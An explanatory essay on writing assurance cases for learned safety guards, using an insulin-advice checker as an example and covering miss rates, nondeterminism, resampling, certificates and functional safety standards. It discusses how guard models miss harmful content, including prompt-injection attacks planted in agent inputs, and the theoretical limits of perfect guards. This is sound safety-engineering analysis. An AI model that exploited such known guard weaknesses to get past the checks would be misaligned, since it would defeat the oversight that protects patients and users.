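# Assurance cases for safety controls that are themselves learned, probabilistic models

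## What an assurance case is, and what a learned safeguard changes

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases to persuade a regulator that an installation is acceptably safe, and makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices write them too. Software companies have started to rely on learned safeguards, which are safety controls in which a trained model, often a large language model, decides whether to block, allow or escalate something. A company might use one to screen a chatbot's replies before customers see them. It is an open question whether anyone can write a convincing assurance case for such a control, and much of the difficulty comes from habits of argument that engineers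 developed for valves and relays.

### The parts of a case

The claim is what the author wants readers to accept. Evidence is what the author cites to support it, such as a test report or an inspection record. The argument explains why this evidence, if sound, is enough for this claim. Context specifies the conditions under which the claim holds. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add that readers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. They also distinguish a case from a checklist, because a developer who has followed every recommended practice still has to explain why the result is safe enough.

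Many authors draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. Take the sliding doors of an office lift, which reopen when a sensor detects somebody between them. A small argument about those doors has four nodes:

- Goal G1, a rectangle at the top: "Closing doors do not injure passengers."
- Context C1, a rounded box beside G1, with a hollow-headed arrow running to it from G1: "Passenger lift in an office building, serviced on schedule."
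- Goal G2, a rectangle below G1, with a solid-headed arrow running down to it from G1: "The doors reopen whenever a person is between them."
- Solution Sn1, a circle below G2, with another solid-headed arrow running down to it: "Report of door tests."

Goals are claims, solutions are references to evidence, and the solid arrows mean "supported by". An author can spell out the reasoning from G2 to G1 by putting a parallelogram, called a strategy, between them. Here the diagram makes it easy to see that the reasoning is weak. A dog's lead may be too thin for the sensor to detect, and doors that shut on it could injure the person holding the other end, even though nobody was standing in the gap. A reason for doubt like this is called a defeater, and a reviewer can add it to the diagram as a challenge to a node or an arrow. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community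 Standard* (2021) acknowledges that the notation records what an author asserts but does not make it true.

### Where safety cases came from, and who reads them

Safety cases spread through British industry after accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the first ones to the nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 men in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

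Older British rules often prescribed specific precautions. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, gives the example of power press regulations that required an appointed person to test every safety device after anyone set the tools. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the operator explains how the plant meets it, on the theory that the people who run a plant know it best. Wilkinson, then an Australian offshore safety official, insists that this is not self-regulation, because the regulator can forbid operation and, once it has accepted a case, running the plant in any other way is an offence. Preparing a case can itself improve safety. While preparing one for a platform from the 1970s, the operator noticed long runs of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing this.

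The readers of an assurance case are the system's own engineers, independent assessors, and whoever makes the decision, usually a regulator or a company's board. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that an air traffic control case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, and warns that reviewers who cannot find the argument tend to check its presentation instead. A review after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 described the same danger of safety cases becoming mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues favour assurance cases but concede that industries adopted them because they look sensible, and that conclusive evidence of their usefulness is lacking.

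### Hazards, demands and misses

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the lift's closing doors. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so doors that often brush a sleeve pose a different risk from doors that very occasionally break an arm. Both definitions come from *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the volume of definitions in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety equipment. The same volume defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, so a "safe" lift may still sometimes hurt somebody.

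Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that this definition of risk fails when one activity can cause several harms. A regular cyclist is certain to get a scratch eventually and might also be killed by a car. Combining the certainty of harm with the severity of a scratch makes cycling seem as risky as using a screwdriver, while combining it with the severity of death makes cycling seem as risky as jumping off a building. In practice, assessing each named harm separately avoids this problem.

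A safety function is an action needed to reach or keep a safe state when a hazard arises, such as reopening a lift's doors. A demand is an occasion on which the safeguard should act, such as when a passenger steps into the gap while the doors are closing. If the doors keep closing, that is a miss. If they reopen because of dust on the sensor, with nobody there, that is a false block, and enough false blocks can stop the lift from leaving the floor. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the safeguard misses a randomly arising demand. For the lift, it is the long-run share of demands on which the doors fail to reopen. Standards sort the required reliability of safety functions into four grades, called safety integrity levels.

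A PFD alone does not tell anyone how often an accident will threaten. For a function with no other protection behind it, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give the relation

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD

so a lift in a busy station needs a better sensor than one in a quiet block of flats if the two are to be equally safe.

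*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* distinguishes two senses in which engineers use the term PFD. For hardware, it usually means average unavailability, the probability, averaged over time, that a device is out of order and so could not respond. That figure depends on how often people test and repair the device. For software, the usual model treats every demand as an independent trial with the same fixed chance of failure, like the toss of a biased coin. A learned safeguard mostly fits the software model, because it can return the wrong verdict even when it has no fault to repair. The model's weakness is its assumption that the chance of failure stays fixed.

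### A safeguard on insulin advice

Suppose a language-model assistant answers questions from people who inject insulin, and a second language model checks each message before the patient sees it. The second model is the learned safeguard, and the assistant is the guarded system. The hazard is advice that would lead a patient to take the wrong amount of insulin. Too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar, loss of consciousness and sometimes death, while too little raises blood sugar and can lead to ketoacidosis, which is also life-threatening. A demand arises whenever the assistant drafts a message that the patient could not safely follow. It is a miss if the safeguard lets that message through, and a false block if it withholds a message that was harmless or that the patient needed.

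In each check, the model receives the draft message, the conversation so far and, if the designers supply it, the patient's prescription, and judges them against a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two downloadable models for this kind of work. The developer writes the policy as text and gives it to the model together with the content. For example, an insulin policy might forbid any change of dose without a recent glucose reading.

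The model then returns a verdict or a score. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, begins its output with the word "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) derives a score from the probability the model assigns to that word. The score is the probability itself if the word is "unsafe", and one minus the probability if it is "safe". Ordinary software compares the score with a threshold and carries out the resulting action. For the insulin assistant, it delivers the message, withholds it or passes it to a nurse.

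### Trading misses against false blocks

Write s(x) for the score of a message x, with higher scores meaning more danger, and t for the threshold. The safeguard blocks x when s(x) ≥ t, and so

miss rate = P(s(x) < t, given that x is a demand)

false block rate = P(s(x) ≥ t, given that x is not a demand)

As t rises, the miss rate rises or stays the same, and the false block rate falls or stays the same. The designer therefore cannot reduce both error rates for a given model by changing t.

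In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and misses when Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, screened emails. A calibration method that limits false alarms reduced the share of legitimate emails flagged from 4.0% to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of bad emails caught from 93.8% to 87.5%, so misses doubled. Newer models may well do better on both measures, but they still need a score threshold for flagging an email.

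A better model can lower the false alarm rate and the miss rate at once, which adjusting the threshold cannot do. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares several guard models on the same items. WildGuard 7B had a lower false alarm rate than Aegis 7B (13.1% against 18.7%) and a lower miss rate (10.9% against 16.7%). ShieldGemma 9B had the lowest false alarm rate, at 3.8%, but missed half of what it should have caught.

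Choosing the threshold t means deciding which error matters more. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets out two rules for choosing it. One maximises the sum of the catch rate on harmful inputs and the pass rate on harmless ones, which weighs a percentage point of misses and a percentage point of false blocks equally. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful example received. This catches every known example, however many harmless messages it blocks, but doesn't guarantee catching harmful messages that nobody has collected yet.

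Commercial operators tend to limit false blocks first, so as not to annoy users, and accept the miss rate that results. A safety case for the insulin checker would have to start from the miss rate. It also could not assume that the threshold can be adjusted freely. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a test in which 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before answering were zero or one, so moving the threshold between them had almost no effect. When false blocks were limited to 1%, the guard's recall, the share of harmful inputs it catches, fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

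Error rates also depend on both the safeguard and the hazard, so a rate measured for one use can't be assumed to hold for another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of a curated set of violations. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads, it missed 46% of the attacks at nearly the same false block rate. A safeguard's good record on hate speech or weapons questions would therefore be weak evidence about its performance on insulin.

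False blocks by the insulin checker can also endanger patients. A patient whose blood sugar is falling needs to be told to take sugar at once, and receives no message if the safeguard blocks that one. A chemical plant can often shut down and wait, but IEC notes that in some situations a safe state exists only under continuous control, and a patient on insulin is close to that situation. The designers have to decide what replaces a blocked message, perhaps fixed emergency instructions or a call from a nurse, and the assurance case has to cover the replacement too.

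### The checker becomes the complicated part

Conventional safety design puts a simple checker around a complicated system. JRC, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the typical example of a tank with level detectors, a programmable controller and valves in the feed line. Even if the chemistry is intricate, the checker's rule can be simply to close the valve if the level is above a set mark. An engineer can read that rule, test it just above and just below the mark, and look up how often such valves stick. Lundteigen and colleagues describe a gas drum with two protections. An electronic circuit opens a valve when the pressure gets too high, and if that fails, the simplest component, a purely mechanical element, opens by itself at a slightly higher pressure.

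IEC reasons similarly when it limits how low a failure probability designers may claim for a single electronic safety system. It says the limit reflects what relatively complex systems can achieve, and that simpler designs might do better. Even the GSN standard's example case for a hypothetical insulin pump relies at one point on simple consistency and reasonableness checks inside the pump.

A learned safeguard reverses the usual arrangement because the checker is itself a large trained model. Nobody wrote its decision rule, and nobody can read that rule from its parameters the way an engineer can read "above the mark, close the valve". Designers accept this because the hazard depends on what a message means. A simple rule can block any dose above the patient's prescribed maximum, and a sensible design would include one, since the older style of safety argument works for it. But "skip tonight's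 injection if you feel fine" contains no number to compare with a limit, and whether it is dangerous depends on the patient and what they have just said.

Engineers add a safeguard because they cannot show by inspection that the assistant, a language model, never gives dangerous insulin advice. The safeguard is a second language model, so they need the same kind of assurance about it. Its job is narrower, though. It returns a verdict where the assistant writes free text, and clinicians can mark each verdict right or wrong, which makes it much easier to test. The evidence for G2 in the lift example was also a test report, but an engineer could look at the sensor and work out which objects it would fail to detect. Clinicians have to find the cases the insulin checker would miss by trying messages.

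## Randomness, unpredictability and what can be proved

When the insulin checker gives the right verdict on a message, a clinician may wonder whether it would give the same verdict tomorrow. Many language models might not, and engineers often give this as a reason to keep such models out of safety work. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of aerospace, rail and car engineers, calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and conventional ones essentially deterministic. That contrast makes three properties easy to confuse. A safeguard is repeatable, or deterministic, if the same input always produces the same verdict. It is predictable if an engineer can work out the verdict without running the safeguard. It is correct if the verdict is right.

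A checker that approves every message is repeatable and predictable but useless. An experienced nurse is usually correct, even though nobody could write down the rule the nurse follows. Only correctness matters to the patient, but repeatability lets engineers replay an incident, and predictability lets them find faults by reasoning, as with the lift's door sensor.

### Where the randomness comes from

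A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software around it draws one, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable one. If the insulin checker reasons in writing before its verdict, one unusual draw early on can change the verdict.

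Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much models' refusal decisions vary when the same request is repeated. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Across all temperatures, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label, depending on the model. The range was 13% to 24% at temperature 1 alone and 5% to 12% at temperature 0, where some of the variation came from inconsistency in the labelling model.

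Much of the variation that remains at temperature 0 comes from arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains how this affects users. Servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. A patient's verdict can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The company asked one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers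 were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Batching rarely changes a safety decision. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) first found that 0.51% of safety labels changed with the batch. A manual review confirmed only 17 of 63 candidates, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a separate test of 55 suspect prompts, 22 labels flipped on the standard software and none with batch-invariant routines. A flip rate of 0.16% is negligible beside a miss rate of 10%, but anyone claiming one miss in a thousand would have to account for it.

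*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that answers at temperature 0 varied with the type and number of processors, and that calculating with more digits almost removed the variation.

Finally, the model can change. A supplier may replace it without changing the product name, and a hosting service may send successive requests to different installations. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares three models that graded proofs. The model served by ten hosting companies varied most between runs, and the model served almost entirely by one company varied least, though three models are too few to establish the cause. An operator can avoid the problem by running its own copy of the model on fixed software and hardware.

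If the operator of the insulin checker does all this, the same message will always get the same verdict, but any errors from training will remain. Delseny and colleagues list three ways training can go wrong: the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right rule, the examples may leave out some real-world cases, and the training procedure may settle on a poor solution. If the examples included nobody on concentrated insulin, the checker might let the same dangerous advice through to every such patient, every time.

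Making a model repeatable can make it less accurate. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, had language models mark school pupils' explanations in mathematics and compared the marks with those of trained human markers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the smallest model's agreement with the human markers was 0.75 with sampling and 0.56 at temperature 0. The larger GPT-5.4 scored about 0.7 either way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, found that scores were highly repeatable but too harsh or too generous, with a bias particular to each model. Repeating the scoring made the estimate more precise without removing that bias.

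### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

Safety engineers made a version of this distinction long before language models existed. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks at a time nobody can foresee. If a hundred lifts have the same door sensor, the sensors will fail in different years, a spare will probably work when the first one breaks, and a new part fixes the fault. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design, the data or the specification, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. If the sensor cannot detect a thin dog lead, all hundred lifts will miss it, and neither a spare nor a new part of the same model will help.

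Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. The same is true of a trained model with fixed parameters. Sampling can make its failures look random, because a checker that samples its output may miss a message on Monday and catch it on Tuesday. But the checker's parameters fix the chance of missing that message, so every copy has the same chance, and replacing the server would not change it.

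### Can a deterministic program have a failure probability?

A failure probability of 0.004 may seem odd for a program that always does the same thing with the same input. The usual defence of such a figure has four steps.

1. For each possible demand, the program either always acts or always misses.
2. Nobody picks the demands to suit or defeat the program. They arrive like tickets from a well-mixed drum, and demand x turns up with frequency q(x). These frequencies are the operational profile.
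3. The chance that the next demand is one the program misses is therefore the sum of q(x) over all the demands it misses.
4. If the draws are independent, and neither the program nor the profile changes, this chance is the same for every demand.

The sum in step 3 is the PFD, and step 4 justifies the biased-coin model that engineers use for software. Suppose the insulin checker misses all bad advice about concentrated insulin, which makes up 3 in 1,000 demands, and about pump failures, which makes up 1 in 1,000, but nothing else. Its PFD is 0.004, even though the checker is deterministic. If the checker's output is sampled, let m(x) be the chance that it misses demand x. The PFD is then the sum of q(x) × m(x) over all demands, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

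Nuclear engineers have applied this reasoning. Chu, Yue and colleagues (2013) explored how to include software failures in reliability models of nuclear plants' digital controls. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) meeting summary describes a demonstration on the control system of a test loop in an Idaho research reactor. The testers took the test demands from accident scenarios in a risk assessment, so that the tests would resemble situations in which the software would have to act.

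Critics object that a program either contains a design fault or doesn't, so a probability only measures the engineers' ignorance. A defender can answer that the demands are random. I think that is right, but it means the PFD describes the program and its users together. If demands about concentrated insulin are twenty times as common at a specialist clinic, at 60 in 1,000, the same checker has a PFD of about 0.06 there. Step 2 fails if somebody searches for messages that get past the checker. Independence fails when a patient who has just had bad advice asks the same thing again in slightly different words.

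Counting faults still requires a profile, because a fault's effect depends on how often demands trigger it. According to the same NRC summary, a subcommittee was sceptical about having experts convert a program's fault density into a failure rate. A PFD for the insulin checker can be meaningful only if it comes with a description of the patients and questions it applies to.

### Running the same check three times

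A designer whose checker misses 10% of demands might run it three times on each message and block the message if any run flags it. The new miss rate depends on how the misses are spread over the demands. If the checker misses demand x with chance m(x), and each run samples afresh, all three runs miss it with chance m(x)³. The new miss rate is the average of m(x)³ over demands, which can be much higher than the 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, that the designer might hope for.

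| How the misses are spread | Miss rate, one run | Miss rate, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each demand has a one in ten chance of a miss | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5% of demands always get through; each of the rest has a 1 in 19 chance | 10% | about 5% |
| 10% of demands always get through | 10% | 10% |

With an average of 10%, the result must lie between 0.1% and 10%, so the 0.1% the designer hoped for is the best case. The extra runs also block more harmless messages. If each run wrongly blocks 1% of them, independently of the others, three runs will block about 3%.

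Testing many messages once each cannot distinguish the rows of the table, because every row gives a miss rate of 10%. The designer has to run each message repeatedly. Suppose the designer takes 1,000 messages that the checker should block and runs each one 20 times with the settings that patients will get. If every message has a one in ten chance of getting through on each run, about 120 will never get through, most of the others will get through between one and four times, and practically none will get through all 20 times. If the misses are fixed, 100 messages will get through every time and the other 900 never will.

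Larsen's experiment had nearly this design, except that it mixed temperatures. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of requests got the same label on all 20 runs. The model refused most of these every time, however, and requests that the models complied with more often tended to be less stable. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. Resampling would probably have caught some of the failures in that set, particularly where the line between acceptable and harmful was unclear.

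Other experiments have had mixed results from combining repeated runs of the same judge. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* tested the designer's rule, under which a proof passes only if all three runs pass it. Agreement with the reference grades rose from 85.1% to 88.8% for one model and from 81.0% to 84.9% for another, while the third did no better than its best single run. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that a majority vote over three runs beat the average single run. Frohn, by contrast, found no significant gain from voting over as many as seven runs. Those models agreed with themselves far more closely (0.89 to 0.97 on the same scale) than they agreed with people (0.70 to 0.76), so there was little random error for a vote to remove. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) notes that a judge that favours whichever answer comes first can still skew the majority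 after many repeats.

Resampling may correct fewer errors as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples for each factual question a model had answered wrongly, and called an error self-consistent if every sample repeated it. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as common as in smaller models or slightly more so. These were 2024 models answering trivia and science questions, so the result may not apply to the insulin checker, but it is a good reason to do the repeat experiment before claiming that extra runs help.

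### What a certificate for a guard model covers

Testing cannot show how a control will handle messages nobody tried. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, but a supplier's "guarantee" may still not close that gap for text. For image classifiers, researchers often try to prove that no small change to the pixels will alter the verdict, which makes sense because a slightly altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. The same reasoning fails for text, where changing a dose from "4 units" to "40 units" adds only one character but could kill the patient.

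*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka, Berrang and Arnaboldi) avoids this difficulty by proving something about the model's internal numbers. A guard classifier of the kind they study works in two stages. A large network turns the message into a list of numbers, h. A small final stage, the classification head, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

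score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The researchers ran 10,000 known toxic texts through the first stage and drew a box around the resulting points. Since σ always rises with z, the lowest score in the box is at the corner where each number with a positive weight is at its smallest and each number with a negative weight is at its largest. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

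In an example with two numbers, h₁ has weight 2 and ranges from 1 to 3, h₂ has weight −1 and ranges from 0 to 1, and b = 0. The worst corner is (1, 1), where the total is 1 and the score is 0.73. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the whole box passes. If h₂ could reach 3, the worst corner would score 0.27 and the certificate would fail.

Kezins and colleagues applied this to three classifiers they had trained, and no box passed for any of them, whether they used one large box or several small ones. A failing corner may not correspond to any text a person could write, and nobody can translate it back into words. But the researchers also found known toxic texts in their set that scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A single box around all the examples contains those texts, so it could not have passed, and its failure adds little to what an ordinary test on the same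 examples would have shown.

They also tried a probabilistic version, which replaces the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the points and computes how much of each distribution scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the results were 90% for the classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for Llama 3.1 8B and 55% for BERT. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, not catch rates on real messages, so nobody could use them in an assurance case as one minus the PFD.

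Even a certificate that passed would cover only the final stage. For the insulin checker, it would show that any message whose internal numbers fall in this region scores above the threshold. The patient needs assurance that messages with dangerous advice score above the threshold, which also depends on the large first stage putting those messages in the region. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they prove nothing about the first stage, and that a type of harm missing from the examples gets no certificate. Their Llama-based classifier was the most accurate but also the hardest to enclose. A box drawn from its known toxic examples contained only 23% of new ones.

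### The proof that no perfect guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (November 2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for some policies, no guard can be perfect. In their model, a policy is a set of forbidden texts, and a guard is a program that always finishes and outputs "block" or "pass". A perfect guard blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one. If the guarded system could produce any finite text, as they assume, a perfect guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text is forbidden.

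If an algorithm can decide whether any given text complies with the policy, it can serve as a perfect guard. Conversely, anyone with a perfect guard could decide whether a text complies by searching for a prompt that makes the system produce it, then giving both to the guard. An undecidable policy has no such algorithm, so it has no perfect guard. Every guard for such a policy must be wrong about infinitely many texts, because if it made only finitely many mistakes, somebody could correct them with a list and make the guard perfect.

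An algorithm can always check text against a list of banned phrases, but a policy against computer programs that would ever do something harmful is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can apply it correctly in every case. A program can first run some other computation and do the harm only if that computation finishes, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can always tell whether a computation will finish. Even a guard that makes random choices cannot avoid this limit. If it always finishes, then for any undecidable policy there is some text on which it is wrong at least half the time.

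None of this implies any particular average error rate, because infinitely many texts can together be extremely rare in use. Amer and colleagues show this with a simple construction. For any operational profile and any small number, say one in a million, some finite list of texts accounts for all but one in a million of the messages that come up. A guard that stores the right verdict for every text on the list, and blocks everything else, never misses and wrongly blocks fewer than one message in a million. The proof gives no way to find those verdicts, so it doesn't help an engineer build the guard. But it means that nobody can use the theorem to argue that the insulin checker must miss 1% of demands, or any other percentage.

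The theorem may not apply to the insulin checker. If the assistant's messages have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a perfect guard exists in principle as an enormous table with a verdict for each message. Amer and colleagues extend their result to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but they assume a reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, which no patient can do. They state that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

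Amer and colleagues' more practical result concerns monitors, which observe actions instead of judging text in advance. A monitor can enforce a rule perfectly if designers can list the harmful actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. For example, an insulin pump can block any single dose above a set maximum. The guarantee covers only that rule, and a smaller dose can still be wrong for the patient. Where the rule depends on what a message means, they recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated kind of attacker.

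## How functional safety standards and EU product law treat learned components

Engineers in many industries already design safety equipment to a tolerated failure rate. Many follow IEC 61508, which grades each safety function by how rarely it must fail. The committee wrote the standard with programmed controllers in mind, so it also requires things that the developer of a trained model can't easily supply. Standards bodies and EU legislators have been trying to address this problem with texts, some in force and some still in draft.

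### From a tolerable accident rate to an integrity level

A function's safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much risk it has to remove. Suppose a tank would overflow once every two years without protection, and the site can tolerate one overflow in a thousand years. Dividing the tolerable rate by the demand rate gives the highest acceptable PFD for the shut-off function: 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002. IEC 61508 has four bands for functions that rarely have to act:

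| Level | PFD | Share of demands missed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | fewer than 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | fewer than 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

The tank needs a SIL 2 function, but if a separate drain deals with nine overflows in ten, a PFD of 0.02 is enough, which is SIL 1. A SIL therefore applies to a function in a particular installation, and a supplier who advertises a "SIL 2" component can only mean that it is good enough to use in a SIL 2 function. For comparison, the email-screening model described earlier had a miss rate of 6.2%, within the SIL 1 band, until recalibration raised it to 12.5%, outside every band.

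These bands apply only if demands arise no more than once a year. For more frequent demands, the IEC instead limits dangerous failures per hour, and even SIL 1 requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. Suppose the insulin assistant drafts one unsafe message a day across 10,000 patients, and the checker has a PFD of 0.004. The checker then misses one about every 250 days, or 6,000 hours, across the whole service, which is far too often for SIL 1. But each patient faces an unsafe draft only once in 27 years on average, so counted per patient, demands are rare enough for the bands to apply, and a PFD of 0.004 is in the SIL 2 band. An assurance case for the checker should give both figures, because a single fault in the shared model can reach every patient.

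### Why a low failure rate is not enough

Assessors normally calculate the PFD from random hardware failures alone, since they have failure records for valves and relays. Software faults are systematic, and IEC 61508 deals with them by controlling how developers specify, write and test the software. Its software part, IEC 61508-3, lists techniques for each stage and grades them for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission.

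A company could therefore show by testing that its insulin checker misses only 4 in 1,000 demands and still fail the assessment, because it could not produce the evidence about process.

An annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international report known as TR 5469, considers how far functional safety techniques work for AI. Many carry over, including statistical testing if developers define a target probability and specify the test set systematically. Most of the difficulties concern the model itself. Coding rules suit the libraries that do the arithmetic but are "very difficult" to apply to a model, and formal verification of a whole AI system is hardly possible. Tracing a design back to its requirements is also hard when nobody can state the requirements fully. The annex gives the example of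 a system that must detect all pedestrians, whose designers would have to list every kind, including a person in a wheelchair. The requirement "block dangerous insulin advice" would be similarly hard to spell out in full.

Some established testing techniques can be applied to learned components but provide very little evidence of safety. For example, IEC 61508-3 includes a test-coverage target that is met when the tests together run every statement in the program. A neural network runs nearly the same statements for every message, so a handful of harmless messages could meet the target without testing the checker on any dangerous advice.

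IEC 61508-3 mentions artificial intelligence in one row of its table on software architecture. The row, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", covers the use of AI to decide how to recover from faults while the system is running. IEC makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. This is narrower than a ban on AI in safety functions. The insulin checker evaluates messages and does not repair the system it runs on. A developer can also use a technique marked "not recommended" if their reasons satisfy the assessor.

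Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, cite the same row but argue that current standards also rule out any design that openly accepts some probability of failing its safety requirements. In their view, a learned component cannot meet the standards directly, because its output can be wrong even when the developers made no mistakes. They add that engineers cannot tell which behaviours retraining has changed, so they must revalidate the whole system each time.

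Morikawa and Matsubara suggest several ways around this, including an independent assessment of how the developer trained the model and evidence of long, safe use. Both would be difficult for an insulin checker built on a language model rented from a supplier. The supplier may not disclose its training data, and may replace the model before it has much of a safety record.

The 2010 text is the second edition, and its wording applies until a new edition replaces it. IEC has been preparing a third, and TR 5469 records that the row on AI fault correction is under review for future editions.

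### A classification for AI in safety functions

*AI at work* (2021) notes that a 2020 international report on trustworthy AI still referred designers of safety-critical functions to conventional protections such as light barriers. In January 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which considers AI inside the safety function itself. TR 5469 is a technical report that sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

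The report offers an example of a classification scheme with two parts. The technology class depends on what engineers know how to demonstrate:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

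The usage level depends on what the AI does. Together they determine what a developer can do:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make its decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate method known |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions, e.g. diagnostics | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate method known |
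| B1 | Helps to develop a function that can decide automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate method known |
| B2 | Helps to develop a function that cannot | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate method known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing standards plus extra requirements | No adequate method known |
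| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At every level except D, the scheme covers only models that finish learning during development. One system can also contain components from several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

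### Where the insulin checker belongs

The insulin checker decides by itself whether a patient receives a message, so its usage level is A1. If a nurse read every draft and the checker only highlighted suspicious sentences, A2 would fit better. The company could also treat the checker as an optional extra at level C and claim no necessary risk reduction from it, but the rest of the system would then have to be safe enough without it. Level D is impossible because a checker that cannot affect which messages reach patients is useless.

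The insulin checker's class is harder to settle. For technology that existing standards don't cover, TR 5469 recommends looking separately at data acquisition, learning from the data, and the finished model's production of outputs. *Functional safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a talk on the draft, explains that developers choose desirable properties for each stage, then methods and acceptance criteria for those properties. For the insulin checker, the data stage might require enough examples of every insulin type and delivery device in the patients' prescriptions. At the learning stage, developers might check that the verdict stays the same when a message is reworded without changing its meaning. At the output stage, clinicians would mark the checker's verdicts on messages not used in training, and the acceptance criterion would be a maximum miss rate.

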